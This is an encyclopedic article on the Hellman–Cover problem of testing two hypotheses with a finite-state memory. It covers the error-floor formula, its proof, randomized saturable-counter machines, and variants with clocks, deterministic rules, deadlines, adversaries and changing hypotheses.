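# Hypothesis testing with finite memory: the Hellman–Cover problem

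## The problem: choosing between two hypotheses with a fixed number of memory states

The Hellman–Cover problem is a problem in statistics and information theory about telling two hypotheses apart with limited memory. An observer receives an endless series of observations, all from one of two known random processes, and must say which process produced them. The observer can keep only a fixed amount of information between observations. In 1970 Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the lowest long-run error rate that any such observer can reach. Unless a single observation can provide arbitrarily strong evidence, this rate is above zero, so the observer keeps making mistakes however many observations arrive.

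Researchers worked on problems of this kind for a few decades and then largely dropped them, but interest has returned in recent years (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023, *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*).

### The coin, and an observer with unlimited memory

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time under hypothesis H1 and 40% of the time under hypothesis H0. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. The observer knows all of these numbers but not which hypothesis is true. The true hypothesis stays the same for the whole series of tosses, and given that hypothesis, the tosses are independent.

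The strength of an observation as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under H0 divided by its probability under H1. This is 0.6/0.4, or 3/2, for tails and 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for heads. A ratio above 1 favours H0 and a ratio below 1 favours H1. For this coin, heads and tails are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so one head cancels one tail. The largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest, written γ, is 2.25.

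Because the tosses are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds of H0 against H1 are

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{t-h}.$$

This expression depends only on the difference between the two counts. Twelve heads and ten tails give H1 a probability of 69%, the same as two heads and no tails. A lead of five heads raises it to 88%, and a lead of ten to 98%. An observer therefore needs to store only the lead.

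If H1 is true, each toss adds 0.2 to the lead of heads on average, so the expected lead is 20 after 100 tosses and 2,000 after 10,000. Chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 10 after 100 tosses to about 100 after 10,000. An observer with unlimited memory who names the hypothesis favoured by the lead is wrong about 2% of the time after 100 tosses, and the chance of error shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue.

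The lead eventually outgrows any range of values that a fixed memory can hold, and never returns to it. Deciding from the first few tosses and ignoring the rest avoids this problem but uses memory poorly. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz examine two versions of this approach in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*. The first stores the opening tosses in full. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different orders, so the observer needs at least that many memory states, and a decision from ten tosses of the example coin is still wrong 27% of the time. The second stores only the number of heads and the number of tosses so far, which the observer needs in order to know when to stop. Deciding from 100 tosses this way gives an error of about 2% and, by their bounds, requires between about 1,200 and 5,100 states. An observer who kept using new tosses might do better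 with far fewer.

### The finite-state machine

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, describe the observer as a finite-state machine. It has $m$ memory states, numbered 1 to $m$, and two rules. The first rule, $f$, gives the next state from the current state and the new observation:

$$T_n = f(T_{n-1}, X_n).$$

Here $X_n$ is the $n$th observation and $T_n$ is the state just after it. The second rule, $d$, assigns each state a guess, either H0 or H1. The machine guesses after every observation and never makes a final decision.

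Both rules are time-invariant, meaning they do not change from toss to toss, so the machine can count tosses only by using its states. The update rule may be random. For example, on tails the machine might move down one state with probability one tenth and otherwise stay where it is. Randomizing the guessing rule does not help, because the resulting error probability is an average of the error probabilities of fixed guessing rules, and at least one of those rules does as well as the average or better.

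The error probability at each step is the average of the probabilities of a wrong guess under the two hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The long-run error is the limit of this probability as the number of observations goes to infinity. The error floor, written P*, is the greatest lower bound on the long-run error over all time-invariant machines with $m$ states.

Sources disagree slightly about what "long-run error" means in this definition. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, say the 1970 paper uses the probability of error at a single very late step, whereas Berg and colleagues say it uses the share of wrong guesses over the whole run. The two can differ when a machine cycles. For example, a machine that alternates between a state that guesses H0 and a state that guesses H1, whatever the coin does, is wrong at every second step. Its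 probability of error never settles, but its share of wrong guesses is one half. The choice of definition doesn't affect the result, because the machines that come close to the floor do not cycle, and for them the two numbers agree.

### Two states and one coin

The simplest useful machine has two states. Tails sends it to state 1, where it guesses H0, and heads sends it to state 2, where it guesses H1, so it stores only the last toss. If H1 is true, 40% of tosses are tails, and if H0 is true, 40% are heads. The machine therefore guesses wrong 40% of the time under either hypothesis, regardless of the number of tosses.

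A more general method gives the same number and also works for machines whose behaviour is less obvious. The next memory state depends only on the current state and the new toss, and the new toss is independent of everything before it. The sequence of states is therefore a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. Each machine has two such chains, one per hypothesis, with the same states but different probabilities of moving between them.

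When every state of such a chain can be reached from every other, the share of time spent in each state settles to a fixed value, regardless of where the machine started. These shares are the stationary distribution. For two states they follow from a simple balance: over a long run, the machine must leave state 1 as often as it comes back. Under H1 it leaves state 1 with probability 0.6 at each step spent there and leaves state 2 with probability 0.4. Therefore

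$$0.6 \times (\text{share of time in state 1}) = 0.4 \times (\text{share of time in state 2}),$$

and since the shares add up to one, they are 40% and 60%. Under H0 the two shares change places. The long-run error is the time spent in state 1 under H1 averaged with the time spent in state 2 under H0, which again gives 40%.

The rule can also depend on the current state. For example, the machine could leave state 1 on every head but leave state 2 on only half of the tails, chosen at random, so that it keeps the guess H1 for longer. Under H1, it then leaves state 1 with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.2, so it spends 75% of its time in state 2 and the error falls from 40% to 25%. Under H0, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so it spends 57% of its time in the wrong state. The average error is about 41%, slightly worse than before. If the machine instead ignores half of the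 tails and half of the heads that would move it, all the probabilities of leaving halve, and it still spends 40% of its time in the wrong state. Hellman and Cover's result implies that no two-state machine can achieve an average error below 40% on this coin.

A machine that decides after one toss and then stops needs an extra state to do as well as the last-toss machine. Add a third state as a starting point, let the first toss send the machine to state 1 or state 2, and keep it there for ever. The long-run error is again 40%, but with three states instead of two. The mistakes also follow a different pattern, because after the first toss this machine is either always right or always wrong. The advantage of continuing to move holds in general. *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970) notes that machines able to keep moving among all their states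 are at least "one state better" than machines that are not.

### What is limited and what is not

The problem restricts only the number of states, $m$, that the machine can hold between observations. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, also measures memory in bits, as $\log_2 m$, so eight bits correspond to 256 states.

The number of observations is unlimited. The machine's designer knows the priors and the chance of heads under each hypothesis, and can choose $f$ and $d$ to suit them. The machine's errors therefore do not come from too little data or wrong assumptions about the two coins, which isolates the effect of memory. The problem is narrower than most real cases of learning, where the possible explanations are themselves uncertain.

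The memory limit also doesn't cover the rules themselves. Cover and Hellman caution that they count the machine's states but not the complexity of computing $f$, which takes it from one state to the next. That computation could in principle be laborious. It is fairly simple in the machines that come close to the lower bound on the probability of error, though they generally need a source of random numbers, which is also not counted.

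The formulation does not allow the machine a clock. Access to the number of tosses so far would in effect give it a second memory, one that grows forever. Berg and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting their survey to time-invariant machines. They point out that allowing a clock without counting it as memory leads to results they call absurd, such as an error arbitrarily close to zero with only three states.

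### From Robbins's bandit to the 1970 result

The problem grew out of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or two coins, without knowing how often each one pays, and wants to win as often as possible. Each time the player chooses the one that looks worse, they may miss a win, but if they never try it, they may never discover that it is better.

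Herbert Robbins, an American statistician, introduced the problem in 1952. His solution, as described in *Herbert Robbins* (Lai and Siegmund, 2018), was to play the arm with the better record so far, except at a sparse set of prescribed times when the player must try the arm with fewer plays. The average winnings then approach those of the better arm. The player has to keep running totals, which grow without limit, as the lead of heads does.

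In 1956 Robbins added a memory limit by letting the player recall only the last few tosses. John Isbell studied this version in 1959, and Smith and Pyke (1965), in *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, found rules uniformly better than those of both predecessors. They conjectured that one rule in a larger class was the best, but nobody had established an optimum by the end of the decade. In 1968 Cover showed that a player with a very small memory could match the better coin's rate of success if the rule could change with the number of tosses. A year later he applied the idea to hypothesis testing and obtained an error that goes to zero with four states and a clock. He noted that the memory in this scheme is truly finite only if something outside it supplies the count.

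Hellman and Cover then solved both problems without the clock. Their bandit paper, published in March 1970, treats two coins whose biases the player knows, without knowing which coin has which. The player must therefore test a hypothesis and bet on it at the same time. Cover and Hellman found that the player can use all of the memory states for the test, reserving none for betting, and can act on the results without disturbing the test. *Learning with Finite Memory*, which deals with testing alone, followed in June.

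Hellman and Cover derived the exact value of the error floor, which depends only on the number of states, the priors and γ. With equal priors, the floor falls roughly exponentially as states are added, so a modest memory can be very accurate, but for a coin like the one in the example the floor never reaches zero. Machines can come arbitrarily close to the floor, but in general none attains it.

A machine with ten states shows why the error probability has a floor. If the machine can move between any two of its states, some sequence of at most nine tosses can take it from a right guess to a wrong one. Under H1, even a run of nine tails has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of starting at any given toss, so such runs keep occurring in an endless series. The designer can make the machine slow to react to them, but a machine that is slow to leave a right guess tends to be slow to leave a wrong one too.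 If the machine instead locks in its guess at some point, it does so on limited evidence and is sometimes wrong.

Both halves of this argument rely on a limit to how strongly a single observation can favour one hypothesis. One toss of the coin can multiply the odds by at most 3/2. If the observations were instead measurements that followed a bell curve around one of two averages, a sufficiently extreme measurement could favour one hypothesis by an arbitrarily large factor. A two-state machine could then bring its error as close to zero as desired by ignoring all but the most extreme measurements, though it would have to wait a very long time for them.

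Lopsided priors produce another kind of exception. If the prior probability of H1 is above about 69%, a two-state machine cannot gather enough evidence from the example coin to justify ever guessing H0. Its best policy is to ignore the tosses and always guess H1.

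## The lowest possible error and the machine that approaches it

With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the prior probabilities of H0 and H1, the error floor that Hellman and Cover derived is

$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{m-1}}-1}{\gamma^{m-1}-1}.$$

When the priors are equal, this simplifies to

$$P^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

For the example coin, the square root of γ is 1.5, so the lowest possible error with $m$ states is $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$. This is 40% for two states, 30.8% for three, 22.9% for four and 16.5% for five. With thirteen states, it falls below 1%.

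The quantity $1.5^{m-1}$ is also the odds that an observer with unlimited memory would assign to H1 after seeing $m-1$ more heads than tails. A lead of four heads makes H1 83.5% likely, and a five-state machine can be right at most 83.5% of the time, however long it runs.

Once the error is small, each extra state divides the lowest possible error by about 1.5. An extra bit of memory doubles the number of states and so roughly squares the error. The lowest possible error is about 1 in 440 with four bits (16 states) and about 1 in 290,000 with five bits.

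An observer needs many more states when the two hypotheses are close together. Cover and Hellman give the example of two coins that land heads 50% and 50.1% of the time. With 500 states, a player who wants to toss the better coin still tosses the worse one about 27% of the time. An observer who has only one of the coins and must say which it is has the same error rate. Reducing that error to 1% would take about 2,300 states.

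### When the prior outweighs the memory

The formula holds only if $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least as large as both $\pi_0/\pi_1$ and $\pi_1/\pi_0$. Otherwise, the best policy is to always guess the hypothesis with the higher prior. This happens, for example, with two states when one hypothesis has a prior above 69%.

Suppose the prior probability of H1 is 90%, or odds of nine to one. An observer who always guesses H1 is wrong 10% of the time. In a three-state machine, the strongest evidence against H1 that any state can represent is $\gamma^{m-1}$, or about 5.1 to one, as the proof below shows. That isn't enough to overturn odds of nine to one, so the machine can't do better than always guessing H1.

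With four states the limit rises to 11.4, just enough to justify guessing H0 occasionally, but the lowest possible error falls only to 9.9%. A machine that comes close to this error is wrong about 1% of the time under H1 and 88% under H0, so it behaves almost like the observer who ignores the coin. With a fifth state, the lowest possible error is 8.3%.

### Why no machine can do better

The proof compares how much time a machine spends in each state under the two hypotheses. It needs to cover only machines that can keep moving among all their states, because the error of any other machine is at least the lower bound for machines with one fewer state.

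Let $\mu_i^0$ and $\mu_i^1$ be the long-run shares of time in state $i$ under H0 and H1, and let

$$\lambda_i = \mu_i^0/\mu_i^1.$$

This is a likelihood ratio for the memory state. Someone who finds the machine in state $i$ after a long run should multiply the odds of H0 by $\lambda_i$. To make few errors, a machine must spend most of its time in states with very high or very low values of $\lambda$. The proof bounds how far apart those values can be.

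The first step is to bound how much the probability of a single move from one state to another can differ between the hypotheses. The hypothesis affects this probability only through the probabilities of the observations, since any random device behaves the same way under both hypotheses. The probability of a given move under H0, divided by its probability under H1, therefore lies between the smallest likelihood ratio, $l_{\min}$, and the largest, $l_{\max}$. For the coin, these are 2/3 and 3/2.

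We order the states by λ, from the one that most favours H1 to the one that most favours H0, and write the ordered values as $\lambda_{(1)} \le \lambda_{(2)} \le \dots \le \lambda_{(m)}$. We then draw a line between the $k$th state and the next. Over a long run the machine must cross this line equally often in each direction, just as the two-state machine had to leave state 1 as often as it came back. Let $F$ be the rate of crossing in each direction under H1.

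Consider the same crossings under H0. Each upward crossing starts from a state whose λ is at most $\lambda_{(k)}$, and the move itself is at most $l_{\max}$ times as likely as under H1. The upward rate is therefore at most $\lambda_{(k)}\,l_{\max}F$. By the same reasoning, the downward rate is at least $\lambda_{(k+1)}\,l_{\min}F$. The two rates are equal, so

$$\lambda_{(k+1)}\,l_{\min} \le \lambda_{(k)}\,l_{\max}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lambda_{(k+1)} \le \gamma\,\lambda_{(k)}.$$

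Neighbouring values of λ differ by at most a factor of γ, and there are $m-1$ gaps between $m$ states, so the largest value is at most $\gamma^{m-1}$ times the smallest. The shares of time add up to one under each hypothesis, so the smallest λ cannot exceed 1, and the largest therefore cannot exceed $\gamma^{m-1}$. By the same argument, no λ can be below $1/\gamma^{m-1}$. These limits are why three states were useless against a 90% prior.

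Let α be the probability of error under H0 and β the probability of error under H1. The machine errs under H0 when it is in a state that guesses H1, and in every such state its share of time under H0 is at least $\lambda_{(1)}$ times its share under H1. Therefore

$$\alpha = \sum_{\text{guess }H_1}\mu_i^0 \;\ge\; \lambda_{(1)}\sum_{\text{guess }H_1}\mu_i^1 = \lambda_{(1)}(1-\beta).$$

Similarly, for the states that guess H0,

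$$\beta = \sum_{\text{guess }H_0}\mu_i^1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lambda_{(m)}}\sum_{\text{guess }H_0}\mu_i^0 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda_{(m)}}.$$

(The corresponding line in the survey by Berg and colleagues has a misprint: its right-hand sum runs over the states that guess H1.) Multiplying the two inequalities and using the limit on $\lambda_{(m)}/\lambda_{(1)}$ gives

$$\alpha\beta \ge \gamma^{-(m-1)}(1-\alpha)(1-\beta).$$

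This inequality restricts the two errors jointly, so a designer can lower one by accepting more of the other. For instance, a five-state machine that is wrong 5% of the time under H0 must be wrong at least 43% of the time under H1.

The last step is to minimise the average error, $\pi_0\alpha+\pi_1\beta$. With equal priors the minimum is at $\alpha=\beta$, where the inequality becomes $\alpha/(1-\alpha)\ge\gamma^{-(m-1)/2}$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the equal-prior floor. This floor is also the lowest value a designer can guarantee for the larger of the two errors, whatever the priors.

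For unequal priors, write $G=\gamma^{m-1}$ and $r=\sqrt{G\pi_1/\pi_0}$. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero along the boundary of the inequality gives

$$\alpha=\frac{r-1}{G-1},\qquad \beta=\frac{G/r-1}{G-1}.$$

Substituting these into the average gives Hellman and Cover's general formula. Neither error can be negative, so the formula holds only when $r$ lies between 1 and $G$, the condition on the priors stated earlier. Outside that range, the minimum is at an end of the boundary, where the machine always makes the same guess.

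### A counter that rarely leaves its ends

Hellman and Cover based the machines that approach the lowest possible error on a saturable counter, whose states form a line. The counter guesses H0 in state 1 and H1 in state $m$. It moves up one state on evidence for H1 and down one state on evidence for H0, but it cannot move past either end. Hellman and Cover made two changes to this design.

The first is to move only on observations with the smallest or largest likelihood ratio and ignore the rest, which Cover and Hellman call "the conservatism that the finite-memory constraint demands". With single coin tosses there is nothing to ignore, since heads and tails are the only outcomes. But if each observation were a group of three tosses, a two-state machine that followed the majority in each group would be wrong 35% of the time. If it moved only on three heads or three tails, it would ignore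 72% of the groups and be wrong only 23% of the time. Ignoring weaker evidence does no harm in the long run, because the observations never run out.

The second change is that the machine leaves its end states only rarely. When it is in state 1 and observes the strongest evidence for H1, it moves up with a small probability δ, the exit probability, and otherwise stays. In state $m$ it moves down on the strongest evidence for H0 with probability κδ, where the constant κ adjusts the balance between the two errors. The machine needs a random device for these moves, and *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that machines without one can be far worse.

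The effect of δ is clear from the stationary distribution. Take the coin under H1. Moves up and down between two middle states must balance, which means

$$0.6\,\mu_i = 0.4\,\mu_{i+1},$$

so each middle state gets 1.5 times as much time as the one below it. The rule for leaving state 1 adds a factor of δ, and the rule for leaving state $m$ adds a factor of κδ:

$$0.6\,\delta\,\mu_1=0.4\,\mu_2,\qquad 0.6\,\mu_{m-1}=0.4\,\kappa\delta\,\mu_m.$$

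Working up from state 1, the shares of time are therefore in the proportions

$$1,\quad 1.5\,\delta,\quad 1.5^2\delta,\quad\dots,\quad 1.5^{m-2}\delta,\quad 1.5^{m-1}/\kappa.$$

Only the middle terms contain δ, so reducing it lowers the share of time spent in the middle states without changing the ratio between the ends. As δ approaches zero, the machine spends almost all its time at the two ends, and with κ equal to 1 it spends $1.5^{m-1}$ times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one. Its error then approaches the lowest possible value, $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$.

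For this coin with equal priors, symmetry makes κ = 1 the best choice. Other coins can require very different values. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time under H1 and 80% under H0 also has a γ of 2.25, so it has the same floor as the first coin for any given number of states. But heads are common under both hypotheses, so a plain counter would spend most of its time near the top in either case. By Managoli and Prabhakaran's formula for κ, a five-state machine for this second coin should be 1,296 times as likely to respond to tails in state 5 as to heads in state 1.

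Unequal priors also change the best κ. In the earlier example of four states and a 90% prior for H1, it is about 0.04, which makes the machine much slower to switch its guess from H1 to H0 than from H0 to H1.

### Five states compared

With five states and κ = 1, the proportions under H1 are 1, 1.5δ, 2.25δ, 3.375δ and 5.0625. States 1 and 2 guess H0, and states 4 and 5 guess H1. The machine reaches state 3 equally often under both hypotheses, so its guess there is right half the time on average, whichever way the designer sets it. Counting half of the time in state 3 as error gives

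$$P_e=\frac{1+2.625\,\delta}{6.0625+7.125\,\delta}.$$

A plain counter, which always leaves an end state when contrary evidence arrives, has δ = 1. A machine with δ = 0 never leaves an end state once it gets there. The table compares these two with machines whose δ is between 0 and 1.

| Five-state machine | Long-run share of time at the ends | Long-run error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain counter, δ = 1 | 46% | 27.5% |
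| δ = 0.1 | 89% | 18.6% |
| δ = 0.01 | 99% | 16.7% |
| Limit as δ approaches zero (the floor) | 100% | 16.5% |
| δ = 0, started in state 3 | 100% | 30.8% |

The plain counter does badly because it spends more than half its time in states 2, 3 and 4, where its guesses are less reliable. H1 is true 83.5% of the time when the counter is in state 5, but only 69% in state 4 and 50% in state 3. The machine with δ = 0.01 has the same five states, and its guesses are just as reliable in each state, but it is nearly always in state 1 or state 5.

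The gap between the two designs grows with the number of states. A plain counter needs 23 states to get its error below 1%, whereas 13 are enough with a sufficiently small δ.

### Why there is no best machine

The error falls steadily as δ shrinks, but setting δ to zero makes it jump from about 16.5% to 30.8%, worse than the plain counter. Cover and Hellman say the same change gives their bandit machine "vastly inferior performance".

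The reason is that a machine with δ = 0 can't correct a mistake. Starting from state 3, it stops as soon as heads or tails are two ahead, and a lead of two points to the wrong hypothesis 31% of the time. This error rate is no better than the floor for three states.

A machine with a positive δ eventually leaves the wrong end. If H1 is true and the machine is in state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 0.6δ at each toss. From there it has a 42% chance of reaching state 5 before falling back to state 1, so the chance of beginning a successful crossing is about 0.249δ per toss. The chance of beginning a crossing from state 5 to state 1 is only about 0.049δ per toss, because tails are rarer and the machine usually returns to state 5 before reaching state 1.

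The first of these rates is about five times the second, whatever the value of δ. With δ = 0.01, the machine typically spends about 400 tosses in state 1 before a successful crossing and about 2,000 in state 5. Making δ ten times smaller makes both periods ten times longer, so the machine takes longer to settle into its long-run behaviour. When δ is zero, both rates are zero, so no later crossing can correct the first result.

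No machine with three or more states can reach the floor on this coin with equal priors. Reaching it would require λ to be the same for all states that guess H1, and the same for all states that guess H0. A machine that moves among all its states would then have at most two values of λ. Those values could differ by at most a factor of γ, whereas reaching the floor requires a factor of $\gamma^{m-1}$. The machine has to pass through middle states to build up strong evidence, and any time it spends there raises its error above the floor. A two-state machine has no middle states, so the last-toss machine can attain the floor exactly.

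### When the floor is zero

The lowest possible error falls as γ grows, and if γ is infinite, it is zero for any machine with at least two states. For a coin, γ is infinite only if one hypothesis makes heads or tails impossible. Suppose the coin has two heads under H1 and is fair under H0. A machine can start by guessing H1 and switch permanently to H0 at the first tail. It is never wrong under H1, and under H0 a tail is certain to come up eventually, so its long-run error is zero.

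The lowest possible error is also zero for the normally distributed measurements described earlier. Suppose their variance is 1 and their mean is +1 under H1 and −1 under H0, as in Cover and Hellman's bandit paper. The likelihood ratio of a measurement $x$ is then $e^{-2x}$, which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero. The two-state machine switches to H1 when a measurement is above a threshold $R$, switches to H0 when one is below $-R$, and ignores the rest.

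With $R=0$, the machine follows the sign of the latest measurement and is wrong 16% of the time. The error falls to 4.4% at $R=1$, 0.8% at $R=2$, and 0.14% at $R=3$, where only about one measurement in 44 is extreme enough to count. Raising $R$ further keeps reducing the error without a random device, but the error never reaches zero, because a measurement beyond the wrong threshold is always possible.

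If the likelihood ratio of a continuous measurement has a finite upper limit and a lower limit above zero, γ is finite and the floor is positive. A measurement exactly at either limit may have probability zero, in which case a machine that moved only on that measurement would never move. Cover and Hellman instead make the machine respond to a small range of measurements whose likelihood ratios are close to the limit. Narrowing that range and reducing δ brings the error as close to the floor as desired.

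## What changes with a clock, no randomness, a deadline, an adversary or a changing world

The error floor applies to machines that have a random device but no clock and observe an unchanging coin for an unlimited time. Cover had already found in 1969 that a clock removes the floor.

### A clock

Cover's machine has four states, stored as two bits. One bit holds the current guess, and the other records whether a run of identical tosses is still unbroken. The machine alternates between two tests. It reads a block of tosses and sets its guess to H1 if every toss is heads, then reads another block and sets its guess to H0 if every toss is tails. If a run breaks, the guess doesn't change. The blocks gradually get longer, and the clock marks where each one begins and ends.

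For the example coin, the blocks in the $i$th pair can each have a length of $\log_2 i$, rounded up. Ignoring the rounding, the probabilities of the two runs under H1 are

$$\text{all heads: } 0.6^{\log_2 i}= i^{-0.74},\qquad \text{all tails: } 0.4^{\log_2 i}= i^{-1.32}.$$

Added up over all $i$, the first series is infinite and the second is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, the machine therefore finds infinitely many runs of heads but only finitely many runs of tails. After the last run of tails and the next run of heads, it guesses H1 for ever. Under H0, heads and tails change places. (The survey by Berg and colleagues exchanges the two probabilities, giving a run of zeros the probability $p^s$ when $p$ is the chance of a one.)

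The error falls slowly. After 1,000 pairs of blocks, or about 18,000 tosses, the machine is still wrong nearly 2% of the time. An observer with unlimited memory reaches that error after 100 tosses. But no four-state machine without a clock can ever get below 22.9%.

Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three and showed that two are not enough. One way to save a state is to test for a run of heads only when the current guess is H0, and for a run of tails only when it is H1. The machine then needs one state for each guess and a third for "run in progress", because the clock shows which kind of run it is.

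Hirschler and Cover (1975), in *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter*, use a machine with eight states and a clock to test whether a coin's probability of heads is rational. The machine works through a growing list of rational numbers, looking for blocks of heads followed by tails in the matching proportion. With probability one it makes only finitely many mistakes, except for a set of irrational values with total length zero.

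These machines use so few states because the clock holds much of the memory. A clock that counts to 18,000 has 18,000 possible values, which combine with Cover's four states to give 72,000 states in total. A Hellman–Cover machine without a clock needs only eleven states for the same long-run error. Berg and colleagues note that, in general, storing the time adds about $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ tosses.

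### No random device

A machine with a clock gains nothing from randomness, since the best rule that can change with time is deterministic. Without a clock, randomness can matter a great deal, and researchers disagreed from the start about whether it should count towards the machine's memory. In July 1970 the computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran criticised Hellman and Cover's solution for relying on hidden memory, arguing that a random device needs memory too. Cover and Hellman replied in the same journal issue that this depends on the application.

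They also rejected Chandrasekaran's conjecture that randomness saves exactly one bit. They said it saves at most one bit when the two coins have opposite biases, as in the example, but can save far more for other pairs. Chandrasekaran responded in *Reply to 'Finite memory hypothesis testing'* (1971).

That year Hellman and Cover proved that randomization can save arbitrarily many states. For any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size is almost as bad as random guessing, while a two-state machine with a random device is almost always right.

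Randomness can save many states when the events that distinguish the hypotheses are rare. Suppose a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses under H1 and once in a million under H0. A two-state machine can switch to H1 whenever it sees heads, and return to H0 on each tails with a probability of about 1 in 32,000. It is wrong 3% of the time. The random return acts as a slow timer, so the machine tends to stay at H1 only if heads come often enough. A deterministic machine that counts the tails since the last heads needs nearly 3,000 states for the same average error. If heads become proportionally rarer under both hypotheses, a two-state machine can do equally well, but the counter needs even more states.

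Hellman proved in 1972 that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory. Adding them multiplies the number of states by a constant, but they become a negligible fraction of the memory's bits as it grows. The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the problem, and no single number is enough for all problems.

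For the example coin, one extra bit of memory is enough to match the floor. A plain counter with an even number of states, $m$, has an error of $1/(1+1.5^{m/2})$. With eight states this is 16.5%, the same as the floor for five states. In general, a plain counter with $2(m-1)$ states matches the floor for $m$ states.

The plain counter fails when heads are common under both hypotheses, as with the coin that lands heads 90% or 80% of the time. Hellman's remedy is to group the tosses. For example, the machine could take tosses in groups of twelve, moving up only if all twelve are heads and down only if the first is tails. It then moves up in 28% of groups and down in 10% with the 90% coin, but up in 7% and down in 20% with the 80% coin. Tracking the position within a group takes extra states, but only a fixed number for each step of the counter, so the error still falls exponentially as the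 memory grows.

Nobody knows exactly how fast the best deterministic machine's error falls as memory grows, but Berg and colleagues bounded the rate in 2020. Their machine stops for good after a long run of heads or tails. On the example coin, with 21 states, it waits for ten in a row and is wrong 2.5% of the time. With large memories, each extra state divides its error by about 1.22, the same as for a plain counter. They note that an older design does better when the two coins have opposite biases, though no machine can beat the factor of 1.5 that randomness allows. The best deterministic factor for this coin is therefore between 1.22 and 1.5, and randomness may save anything from almost no memory to one bit.

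Their limit on deterministic machines is more informative for lopsided coins. With randomness, a designer can make a move as unlikely as they want, but in a deterministic machine every possible move is at least as likely as the rarer side of the coin. Some state is therefore fairly common under both hypotheses, and whatever the machine guesses there will often be wrong. If heads has a probability of 99% under H1 and 40% under H0, each extra state divides the error by about 12 with randomness, but by at most about 2.15 without it. As the 99% approaches 100%, the first factor grows without limit while the second approaches 2.5, which Berg and colleagues show is achievable.

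### A deadline

Machines whose long-run error is close to the floor do badly when time is short, because they are slow to correct mistakes. Suppose the five-state machine for the example coin starts in the middle and must decide after 100 tosses. With δ = 0.01 it is wrong about 27% of the time, no better than a plain counter. With δ = 0.1 it is wrong only 19% of the time, although its long-run error is higher.

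Flower and Hellman (1972), in *Hypothesis testing with finite memory in finite time*, studied small samples of binary observations, noting that most earlier work dealt with large samples. Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, studied the best exit probability when the number of observations is fixed.

For the five-state machine, when δ is small, the error after $n$ tosses is roughly

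$$0.165+0.24\,\delta+0.14\,e^{-0.3\,\delta n}.$$

The first term is the floor. The second comes from time spent in the middle states, and the third from early mistakes that the machine has not yet corrected. Reducing δ lowers the second term but raises the third. The sum is smallest when

$$\delta\approx\frac{\ln(n/5.6)}{0.3\,n},$$

which is about 0.1 for 100 tosses, 0.017 for 1,000 and 0.0025 for 10,000. The best δ shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/n$. If it shrank in proportion to $1/n$, the machine would have the same limited chance of correcting an early mistake however long the deadline.

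With the best δ, the error after 1,000 tosses is 17.0%, already close to the floor, so for this coin a moderate deadline raises the error only slightly. A deadline can matter much more in other problems. In parity learning, the observer must discover a hidden string of $d$ bits. Each observation picks out a random set of positions and reveals whether the number of ones there is odd or even. An observer who can store about $d^2$ bits needs only about $d$ observations, because each one is an equation and the observer can solve them together. Ran Raz proved that with less than $d^2/25$ bits, the observer needs at least $2^{d/25}$ observations. For a string of 1,000 bits, an observer with less than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least about a trillion observations. Berg and colleagues know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the whole trade-off between observations and memory.

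### An adversary

So far the probability of heads has been fixed under each hypothesis. Managoli and Prabhakaran let an opponent choose it before each toss, within a permitted range that depends on the true hypothesis. The opponent knows which hypothesis is true and sees all past tosses and machine states. The machine can randomize but has no clock.

Suppose the opponent can choose any probability of heads from 55% to 65% under H1, and from 35% to 45% under H0. The hardest pair to tell apart is 55% and 45%, for which γ is about 1.49 instead of 2.25. With five states, the error floor rises from 16.5% for the original coin to 30.9%, and an error below 1% requires 24 states instead of 13. If both ranges included 50%, γ would be 1 and no amount of memory would help.

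The opponent's detailed knowledge doesn't help in this example, because always using the 55% coin under H1 and the 45% coin under H0 does as much damage as any strategy that reacts to the machine. The saturable counter designed for that pair does at least as well against any other permitted choice, since each toss is then at least as likely to move the counter in the right direction.

The analysis is harder when an observation has more than two possible values, because there may be no single value that is good evidence under every permitted distribution. Managoli and Prabhakaran's machine moves up or down with probabilities that depend on the value observed. They prove that with one extra state it does at least as well against the opponent as any machine without that state. The error therefore falls at the rate set by the hardest permitted pair, although the exact minimum error is known only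 in some cases.

The opponent can vary the coin but can't change which hypothesis is true. If the true hypothesis can change, the value of memory changes much more.

### A changing world

In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms*, Yakowitz outlined some early results on finite machines that track changing hypotheses. In *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, Monte and Said (2013) analysed the case of two hypotheses in detail. In their model, the true hypothesis switches with a fixed probability between observations, and the observer tries to match it at each step.

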